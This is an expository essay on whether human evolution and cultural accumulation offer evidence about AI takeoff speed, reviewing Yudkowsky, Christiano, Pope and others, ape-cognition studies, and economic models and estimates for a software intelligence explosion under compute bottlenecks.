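This sets a minimum for how much each mutation raised fitness, but later mutations could still have added less intelligence than earlier ones. If everybody wants the cleverest mate, for example, being very slightly cleverer could bring many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this kind of sexual selection would weaken the argument, but thinks that finding diminishing returns in the record requires a "baroque interpretation" of it.

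Yudkowsky also thinks that if returns to intelligence were diminishing, other species should have nearly caught up with us. Millions of species are poisonous and none has pulled far ahead of the rest, but chimpanzees never came close to developing language. Neanderthals, however, had brains as large as ours and were near rivals until they died out only about 40,000 years ago. Their extinction makes the present gap look wider than the one evolution produced.

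Yudkowsky doesn't claim that each improvement in the brain's algorithms made the next one easier to find, though that finding would most help the argument for an intelligence explosion. Selection probably intensified, so the apparent acceleration in hominin intelligence is also consistent with constant returns to each unit of selection.

### Brain growth as a by-product

The first step of Yudkowsky's argument is that brains grow because selection favours larger brains. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a model in which they grow without any direct selection for brain size.

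The model follows a population of females as they age. Each female's energy budget depends on her body size and how well she obtains food. Her genes determine how the energy available for growth is divided among her brain, her ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) and the rest of her body. The brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills. She uses these skills to obtain food alone, with a partner, or in competition with others. Fertility is proportional to the mass of follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg, and the chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant. Mutations alter how the genes divide the energy, and those that raise fitness spread.

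González-Forero obtained the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species by changing only the mix of challenges, the returns to learning and the way partners' skills combine. In the run that ends with *H. sapiens*, the brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

In this model, selection acts directly only on the follicles. Mutations that enlarge the brain spread because they also tend to give a female more follicles later in life, when the skills she learned while young bring in more food. Without that genetic correlation, the brain would not evolve. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) therefore describes the human brain as a "spandrel", a by-product of selection for something else.

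This weakens the first step of Yudkowsky's argument but does not remove it, because his "benefit" includes indirect effects, such as a brain raising fertility by finding food. When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles count indirect effects, selection mostly favours larger brains early in the simulated expansion. By the end it slightly favours smaller brains, but these don't evolve, because genes control brain size only through growth, and growth links the brain to other traits. The brain therefore settles at a size where marginal benefit does not equal marginal cost. If real brains evolved like this, we could not infer the returns to intelligence from brain size.

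The absence of direct selection also follows from the model's assumptions. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so intelligence cannot help a female escape a predator or attract a better mate. An earlier study concluded that selection for brain size must have driven the expansion, but it assumed that selection on other traits didn't matter. DeCasien and colleagues report that recent comparative studies largely reject developmental constraints as a major influence on brain structure, though structure is not quite the same as overall size.

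Matching the final sizes only weakly supports the model, because González-Forero chose the mix of challenges to produce them. The paths to those sizes are a better test, and some are wrong. Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size in about 1.1 million years, much earlier than in the fossil record, and the simulated brain of *H. habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams. González-Forero says the work shows why human brain size could have evolved but doesn't establish why it did.

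Other results from the model partly support Yudkowsky. In the model, brains reach human size only if individuals often have to solve hard foraging problems alone. When they can rely on a partner's skills, smaller brains evolve. Much as Yudkowsky supposed, the returns to learning must also diminish only weakly, so that a new skill still brings plenty of extra food to someone who already has many skills. With strongly diminishing returns, the model produces *H. erectus* and smaller-brained species, but not Neanderthals or modern humans.

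But returns to learning diminish in every version of the model, and adult skill is proportional to brain mass. Human-sized brains evolve without any increase in how much skill each gram of brain can hold. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that the change from strongly to weakly diminishing returns may come from cumulative culture rather than from the brain. When people pass on knowledge and add to it over generations, a skilled person has more left to learn. The model doesn't simulate culture, so this is an interpretation.

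### Only successful lineages ask

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast the possibility that most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. Wherever intelligent beings exist, they will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, so we can't tell from its success on Earth alone which possibility is true.

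One response is the self-indication assumption, under which our own existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers. It favours theories on which intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of what the fossils show, and some philosophers find this objectionable. Without the assumption, we have to look at the timing of events.

Yudkowsky explains the timing of very improbable evolutionary steps by imagining lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes at least ten hours on average. Among the few who finish, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours takes no longer, on average, than one that normally takes ten. Improbable steps should likewise be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history. If life on Earth passed five of them in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than 5 million years is about 0.6 per cent. The path from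 *Australopithecus* to humans therefore probably contained no such step. One could still have occurred much earlier, for instance at the origin of complex cells.

We study hominin brains because they became so large, which is another observer selection effect. If brain size drifted up and down in many lineages, the lineage whose brains grew most would show a long period of growth even if the average return was small. In a survey of 251 fossil sequences that Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite, directional change best described only 5 per cent. Our own ancestors therefore probably give too high an estimate of the usual return to a larger brain. This may matter less for AI, since developers can also try many designs and continue with the best.

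### From fitness to research

Yudkowsky measures the returns to intelligence in offspring, but an intelligence explosion depends on returns in research. He separates the question of whether a larger brain improves thinking from whether better thinking leads to more offspring, and notes that John von Neumann had only one child. Von Neumann's scientific output was far more than twice the average, although his brain doesn't seem to have been even twice the average size. Among modern people, at least, large differences in research ability don't require large differences in brain size.

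Fitness could understate the returns to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a smarter animal may mature more slowly and need more food, and that learning does little for an animal that will probably die young. Fitness could also overstate the returns, because a small advantage is enough to outwit a rival, whereas solving only part of a research problem may bring no reward. We don't know which error is larger. DeCasien and colleagues note that brains have grown in different ways in different primates, often through larger visual areas, so a larger brain need not mean greater general ability.

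Even so, Yudkowsky thinks we can learn something about engineering from evolution, because engineers can plan ahead and natural selection cannot. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is useless, but people build wheels easily. A design problem should therefore be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to *H. erectus* and less than 2 million more to reach us. So Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equal to *H. erectus* and another ninety to reach human level.

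That is a reason to doubt that progress will stall just below human ability. The argument depends on AI developing in roughly the order that brains did. Yudkowsky allows that engineers might match *H. erectus* on most tasks with methods that don't extend to the rest of what people do, just as chess programs already play well without thinking like a person. The argument is also only weak evidence about progress beyond human level, because evolution has produced no example of it.

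## Did humans pull ahead through brains or through culture?

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 6 million years ago. There are now about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what people do with their forests. Yet a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and it reached roughly its present size long before anyone farmed or wrote. If a modest change to the brain could make humans this much more powerful, perhaps AI systems could also become much more powerful after a modest change.

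Most of the human advantage seems to have come from cumulative culture, the knowledge that builds up over generations. But learning that much from others required a human brain. AI training already captures a large part of what culture gave our ancestors, so AI probably won't repeat the human jump in the same way. It could still gain a lot from learning on the job, because a model usually loses what it learns while working for one user before it works for the next.

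### A long delay

For more than a million years, hominins made much the same kind of stone handaxe. According to *The acheulean handaxe*, tools began to change far faster after these handaxes disappeared, 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. One explanation is that the brain improved, for example through better working memory. If that happened about 100,000 years ago, it would explain why signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, but not why they vanish between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and return later. Traditions can die out and start again within a few generations, but a useful gene is unlikely to do so.

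The case for culture is stronger for the last 12,000 years. Farming began about 500 generations ago, which left little time for brains to change. Children whose ancestors never farmed or wrote also learn to do both if they grow up among people who do. So the gap between a stone-age band and an industrial country comes almost entirely from accumulated knowledge. It is harder to explain why our ancestors started accumulating knowledge and chimpanzees didn't.

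### Christiano: evolution wasn't trying

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential answer in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Christiano expected a "slow" takeoff, in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. This would still be far faster than any growth in history. He argued that, despite appearances, the human jump isn't evidence for a more sudden takeoff.

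1. Selection among chimpanzees favours finding food, mating and getting along in a group. It hardly favours making technology or building up culture.
2. Simple changes could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at those things, and selection would have had little reason to find them.
3. Selection can't look ahead. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even if the group gains a great deal.
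4. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to pay, they improved quickly.
5. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they should find such changes early, and usefulness should rise without a comparable jump.

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* illustrated this with a student who spends years on physics and then needs abstract algebra for a problem in relativity. The student picks up algebra very quickly, having already learned a lot of mathematics while studying physics. Their ability in algebra leaps without any similar leap in physics, and on Christiano's account, human technology is like the algebra.

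Ngo found this plausible but far from convincing, and offered another reason why chimpanzees lack advanced culture. Culture may be of little use to an animal that copies badly. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The expected number of learners, counting the one who fails, is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile, even if selection had favoured culture from the start. Another commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can keep might still rise smoothly. Ngo accepted the point but thought accuracy would matter more where one skill depends on another.

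Ngo put a 40 per cent probability on the main explanation being that culture wasn't useful enough to less capable animals, 45 per cent on selection not favouring it directly, and 15 per cent on it being too complex for them to acquire. These are rough guesses, and the argument is far from settled. If copying accuracy caused the jump, we would learn something about minds in general, whereas Christiano's explanation concerns only what evolution happened to select for.

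Developers can also overlook simple ideas. Ngo cites neural networks, which most AI researchers dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. An idea found late may have a larger effect because developers have more compute to use with it. They also can't always train for what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that useful skills would follow, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and they became capable of engineering. Ngo gave only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change.

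The reasoning models that arrived in 2024 are a partial test of whether AI developers miss simple changes that bring large gains. Training a model by reinforcement learning to reason at length was fairly simple and brought large gains, so developers had overlooked some of what their models could do. But the result was a few years of faster progress on benchmarks, which is tiny next to the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer.

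### Yudkowsky: the design exists

In exchanges with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky argued that human evolution is evidence about how minds work, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection changed relatively few genes after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Those changes spread because they helped with problems such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet the resulting brains could later master metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concluded that some fairly small change to an ape-like mind must make it able to learn almost anything, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

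Yudkowsky also rejected the assumption that a design with most of the right parts should have most of the effect. By his rough count, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our brain machinery but far less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world. Similarly, a tiny rise in k, the neutron multiplication factor, made the chain reaction in Fermi's pile self-sustaining. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the reply as saying that progress may look gradual afterwards, once we know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual to the people living through it.

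Yudkowsky conceded to Christiano that if developers aim for generality, its growth should differ at least somewhat from its growth in evolution. He also found it very plausible that AI will first become general while still weaker overall than a human. But he saw no reason to expect years between the first general system and an overwhelming one, because developers could give the first system a hundred times the compute.

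This argument establishes that a general learner is possible, which few people in the debate deny, but it gives much less information about how AI will become one. Since 2021, AI has become useful in a wide range of jobs while its measured abilities have risen fairly steadily, which is closer to what Christiano expected. Yudkowsky allowed that shallower systems with large effects might come first, so this record doesn't rule out a later jump.

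### Pope: a one-time gain

AI researcher Quintin Pope tried to fully explain humans' jump in ability in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He was responding to Nate Soares's idea that AI abilities might suddenly generalise widely while alignment doesn't. His argument about abilities has these steps.

1. An animal learns throughout its life, and nearly all of that learning disappears when it dies.
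2. Only genes carry information to the next generation, and selection changes them slightly each time.
3. Humans found a way to pass some learning on directly, through culture.
4. Brains learn far faster than genes change, so saving even a small share of what they learned made progress vastly quicker.
5. AI developers don't throw learning away like this, so AI has no comparable gain waiting.

Pope calculates that if a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion per generation, while evolution makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The calculation treats a brain update and a round of natural selection as equally informative, and the share that survives is a guess. But even if the ratio is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as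 fast.

AI developers put most of their compute into training one large model, after tuning the method on much smaller ones. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final run. To reproduce the conditions of human evolution, developers would have to start millions of models from scratch, let each learn for a lifetime, make one small change to the shared design and then delete them all.

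Developers often train a new model from scratch too, but this loses comparatively little because each leading model uses much more compute than the one before. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a company trains one model a year, all its earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the latest (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on). Reusing that compute perfectly would give a gain of 25 per cent, compared with the factor of 100,000 in Pope's estimate for culture.

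Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, since AI could speed up AI research or collect its own training data, for example by running a rapid series of biology experiments. But Pope expects either to produce a smaller relative jump than culture gave our ancestors. Pope also attributes the breadth of human ability mostly to growth in what there was to learn, not to a change in the brain. If so, AI should not suddenly become much more general without much broader training data.

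One reader pointed out that Pope explains only the first of two human jumps. Farming societies later outgrew other human groups just as dramatically, although those groups already had culture. Perhaps farming supported more people, who could then keep and combine more knowledge. The second jump would then have come from a feedback loop between population and technology, and AI could have a similar loop.

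### Was there really a bottleneck?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks Pope's historical account is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes, including teaching, imitation, conditions in the womb and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two parts of the cortex respond both when the animal does something and when it sees another do the same, which seems like plenty of capacity for imitation. Kulveit asks why animals hadn't already evolved to pass on more learning if doing so would have been so valuable.

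Research on apes supports part of this. Many field researchers accept that apes have cultures, and *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes a long-running complaint that scientists hold them to a stricter standard than humans, whose local customs count as culture without proof that people learned each one by imitation or teaching. But the same researchers agree that humans have far more culture than any other primate. As a reader told Kulveit, Pope's first step still holds if we reword it to say that animals may inherit habits but hardly ever improve on them generation after generation.

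Kulveit proposes instead that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution. Once each useful idea spread to more than one new person on average (Fermi's k, applied to ideas), ideas could multiply, vary and compete as genes do, but much faster. This led to the use of fire, language and trade. In this version, our ancestors may already have had enough capacity for imitation and lacked only the first ideas worth spreading. Kulveit compares this to a spell that works only if somebody happens on the right words. A similar lucky find in AI could produce an unexpected jump.

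Evidence from modern humans can't easily settle which account is right. Our genes kept changing for some ten thousand generations after culture became important, so our talent for learning from others may be a result of culture as well as a cause. Kulveit notes that chihuahuas are harmless and loyal, but nobody would conclude that those qualities were already latent in their wolf ancestors.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Pope's conclusion that once we understand the jump in human ability, we can learn nothing more about AI from evolution. He argued that if human ability had instead risen slowly over millions of years, everyone would have counted that as evidence for gradual AI progress, so the jump must be some evidence against it.

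How much the human jump counts as evidence depends on Pope's explanation. Suppose a jump had a 90 per cent chance of happening if small improvements to minds often bring great leaps, and a 30 per cent chance if they don't. Seeing the jump then triples the odds that small improvements often bring great leaps. But if Pope is right that the loss of learning at death made a jump almost certain either way, the odds barely move. Mowshowitz is right that the jump is still some evidence, because nobody can be sure that Pope's explanation is correct, but it is much weaker evidence than it would be if we had no explanation.

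Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff closely resemble what humans did when they worked out how to teach one another and created better material to learn from. An AI as good as a human researcher, running faster and in many copies, might speed up research by orders of magnitude. That is a reason to expect fast progress, but the argument depends on what limits research, not on human prehistory.

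### Toddlers and apes

Young children should beat apes at all kinds of tasks if humans pulled ahead because their brains are better for every purpose, but mainly at social tasks if the main difference is the ability to learn from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent a total of three to five hours on 16 tasks.

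| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Understanding cues to a hidden reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, although a child of that age has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. The children got about twice as many right as the chimpanzees on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that human children have special skills for learning what their group knows, and that other human abilities largely grow from these skills.

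The result is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. Learning from a demonstration makes up a third of the social score but was tested in only three trials. Without it, the children's lead shrinks to about 69 per cent against 49. The children also did better on three of the four cause-and-effect tasks, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

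Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, make the more basic criticism that the apes and children differed in ways other than species, any of which might have lowered the apes' social scores. The apes took the tests in cages, while the children took them in a laboratory room with a parent present. The children had grown up with people who point at things all day, and researchers recruited them differently. They were two years old, while the apes were between 3 and 21. In another study, two apes raised among people followed pointing about as well as children did, although the average for all the apes was lower.

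The physical tests may also miss a real difference in general intelligence between apes and children, because they barely separate apes from monkeys or ravens. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of apes, though a baboon's brain weighs about a third as much as a chimpanzee's. Ravens, with much smaller brains, do about as well. The comparison of apes and children therefore supports the idea that humans are unusually good social learners, but it doesn't rule out that they are also cleverer in other ways.

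### Islands, farmers and paper planes

If accumulated culture drives technology, larger groups should have more technology, because they contain more inventors and are less likely to lose a skill when the few people who know it die. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* adds that groups in contact can combine their tools. Comparing these groups holds the brain roughly constant, since all of them are human.

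Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd studied the fishing tools used in ten Pacific island groups at about the time Europeans arrived. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a baited crab trap scored 16. Their *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* found that islands with fewer people had simpler tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found the same in 40 groups of small-scale food producers. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in their total number of parts. Better tools could also have led to larger populations by feeding more people.

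The pattern mostly disappears among hunter-gatherers. *Tool use as adaptation* reports that early North American groups had richer toolkits where food supplies were riskier, not where there were more people. *Expanding the causal menu* says that over two-thirds of tests have failed to support the population theory. The theory's best-known example is Tasmania, whose people supposedly lost technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) says the Tasmanian record contradicts the theory's predictions. Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but kept making canoes, clothes and more complex stone tools.

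*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people who could copy one earlier paper plane made planes that flew further over successive generations, but people shown two or four planes did not improve. The extra examples may have overloaded their memory. But anyone can fold a decent paper plane alone, and the groups that could copy one plane improved no more than people who worked without copying. Large populations should matter most for technology that no single person could invent.

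Population size is therefore a poor general predictor of technology, though it does seem to matter among food producers. This weakens one account of how culture grows but doesn't support the idea that brains explain the differences, because no two of these groups differed by anything close to the gap between humans and apes. Culture still needed a human brain, which would have achieved little on its own. No ape raised by people has gone on to learn a trade or teach one to its young.

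### What AI could still gain in one step

A trained AI model is a file, and a copy contains everything the original learned, so AI already avoids the copying errors that limited early human culture. A person needs about twenty years to learn what an adult knows, but a laboratory that trains its first fully capable AI researcher could run thousands of copies the same day if it had the chips. Any resulting jump would come when the model becomes good enough to be worth copying.

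Developers have only partly solved how to share what separate copies of a model learn. During training, thousands of chips process different data and combine their results into one set of parameters. After release, developers have generally kept those parameters fixed. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then asking about it in a new chat. The explanation doesn't carry over, much as Pope's animals die with everything they learned. Saved notes help, and developers can train the next model on records of the last one's work, but both methods lose much of the detail. Pope's fifth step therefore holds for training but is much weaker for models in use.

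Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself as it works, would close this gap. If a company used ten times as much compute to run a model as to train it, and the model learned equally well from both, its learning would draw on eleven times the training compute. At fivefold growth a year, developers would get the same increase from larger training runs in about a year and a half. The gain would be large and sudden, but thousands of times smaller than Pope's estimate for culture.

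The real gain could be smaller, because much everyday work is repetitive and companies may not be allowed to learn from private data. It could also be larger, because the internet lacks experience of long, difficult jobs, and a million copies of an AI could pool what they learn from such jobs in a way that a million people can't. A method that learned as much from each example as a person does would increase the gain further.

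Christiano's argument suggests that this gain will arrive in pieces, because developers know that forgetting is a weakness and can sell every partial solution. Ngo's point about late discoveries suggests that it could arrive suddenly. If a good method is found only after millions of copies are already at work, the first company to use it could gain a great deal in a few months. The copies might then learn to do AI research better and use what they learned to redesign their successors. People never had that option, because they could improve what they taught their children but not their children's brains.

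## When would AI research done by AI sustain its own acceleration?

If AI systems do the research that produces their successors, every gain in efficiency adds to the research workforce. But the next gain is usually harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Economists have a standard model for weighing these two effects, and estimates based on past AI research are close to the threshold for sustained acceleration, with wide margins of error on both sides. Whether acceleration continues also depends on how much researchers can achieve without more compute for experiments, which nobody has measured well.

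### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. For AI, it can be written as

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplication. Researchers who work at the same time often try the same ideas, so twice as many people achieve less than twice as much. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff speeds up progress by 41 per cent.

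The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see if we divide both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δL^λA^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, the growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles. AI developers have already made some of the easiest gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between parameters and data, which developers can do only once. Cunningham and colleagues point out a similar pattern in other industries, from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research effort.

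Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each AI researcher needs a certain amount of compute to run, so when efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many. Labour is then L = CA, where C is the stock of compute, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = δC^λA^(λ−β)

The growth rate of A rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if λ/β is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* shows that A would then become infinite in a finite time.

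Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call the ratio λ/β the returns to software R&D, or r, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord uses r for the exponent of A in the full equation, 1 + λ − β. That exponent is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, but an r of 1.2 means different things under the two definitions.

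Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If r is 1.2, the second doubling requires 1.78 times as much research as the first (2^(1/1.2)), but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes only 89 per cent as long. If r is 0.7, the second doubling requires 2.69 times as much research, so even with twice the workforce it takes 35 per cent longer than the first.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
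|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 16.2 months |
| Third | 9.5 months | 21.7 months |
| Fourth | 8.5 months | 29.3 months |
| Fifth | 7.6 months | 39.4 months |
| First ten together | 6.3 years | 53 years |

Progress continues even when r is below 1. At 0.7, efficiency still rises a thousandfold eventually. More duplication of research makes both the acceleration when r is above 1 and the slowdown when it is below 1 more gradual. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 94 per cent as long as the one before.

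### Estimates of r

In this model, when research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Tadepalli's central figures are 0.92 a year for efficiency (about 2.5-fold growth) and 0.86 a year for the staff of leading laboratories (about 2.4-fold), which give an r of 1.07.

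Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of AI and found values between 1 and 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) covers computer vision, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers chess programs, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers both vision and language models.

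| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

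Most of the central estimates are above 1, and the one for language models, the most relevant area, is well above it. But the ranges understate the real uncertainty, because nobody has a good measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill object that counts of published papers leave out ideas that came from other fields or moved from universities into companies. Company headcounts include salespeople. Research effort also includes compute. Tadepalli gives an alternative estimate where experimental compute makes up two-thirds of the effort, which then grows by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. That lowers r from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold of 1, with the efficiency data unchanged.

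Ho and Whitfill conclude that more historical data won't settle the question and that the field needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

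### Why rates of algorithmic progress differ

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more than estimates of research effort. The table lists several from the papers by Cunningham and colleagues and by Tadepalli. The last column gives the r implied by each estimate if research effort grew by 0.86 a year. These values of r are only a rough guide because the efficiency and staff figures come from different periods.

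| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining changes that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Pretraining of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

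One reason for the disagreement is that researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They estimate how much a model should have improved from using more compute, then credit the rest of its improvement to better methods. Any error in the compute figure therefore distorts the efficiency estimate, and compute figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain because developers publish so little. The 3.5-fold estimate has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

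The estimates also cover different stages of development. A study of pretraining misses improvements in reinforcement learning and in the data used for it, which produced much of the progress after 2024. This could explain why the estimate published in 2026, which covers all stages, is so much higher than the older ones for pretraining.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that scale also makes a large difference for Transformers and LSTMs. Its experiments account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of about 2.6 over eleven years is in the first row of the table. Cunningham and colleagues take figures of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale from the same study.

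The price of running a model that reaches a fixed score has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Much of this drop comes from cheaper chips and changes in what companies charge. Developers can also lower the running cost by training a small model for longer than usual or by using distillation. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut the running cost about tenfold. A laboratory with fixed compute would have to take that extra compute from its other work.

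So part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the cost of running a model of fixed ability, while how good they are depends on what the laboratory can train with its compute. The simple model uses one number, A, for both.

### The compute bottleneck

AI is an experimental science. Researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and training takes compute, so a million AI researchers who shared enough compute for ten experiments a day would spend most of their time waiting. Tom Davidson tries to make this objection precise in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a formula that economists apply to workers and machinery:

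Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour, and all three equal 1 today. Compute and labour each have a weight of one half. The parameter ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, they are complements, so a shortage of either limits software progress. If labour then becomes unlimited while K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is 2^5, or 32, when ρ is −0.2, and 2^2.5, or just under 6, when ρ is −0.4.

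| Cognitive labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI had made the objection using a ρ of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson was told that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the highest possible pace between 2 and 100 times today's.

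A 32-fold speed-up would still be enormous, but it could not sustain itself. The formula gives the pace before ideas get harder to find. Near the ceiling, extra labour adds almost nothing, so research effort is nearly constant, and in the Jones model constant effort means slowing growth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) proves more generally that if compute and labour are complements, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises, in which case a fixed human staff could also produce one. Even when ρ is exactly zero, only labour's share of the research effort feeds back into itself. With equal shares, λ/β would have to be above 2 instead of 1.

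Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure how well labour replaces compute in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a laboratory can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. The size of the response gives the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

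The first version of the test counted all research compute and gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute and an explosion would be possible. The second counted the number of experiments a laboratory could afford to run at close to the size of the largest training runs. Those runs had grown so much that the price of such experiments had risen faster than pay. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

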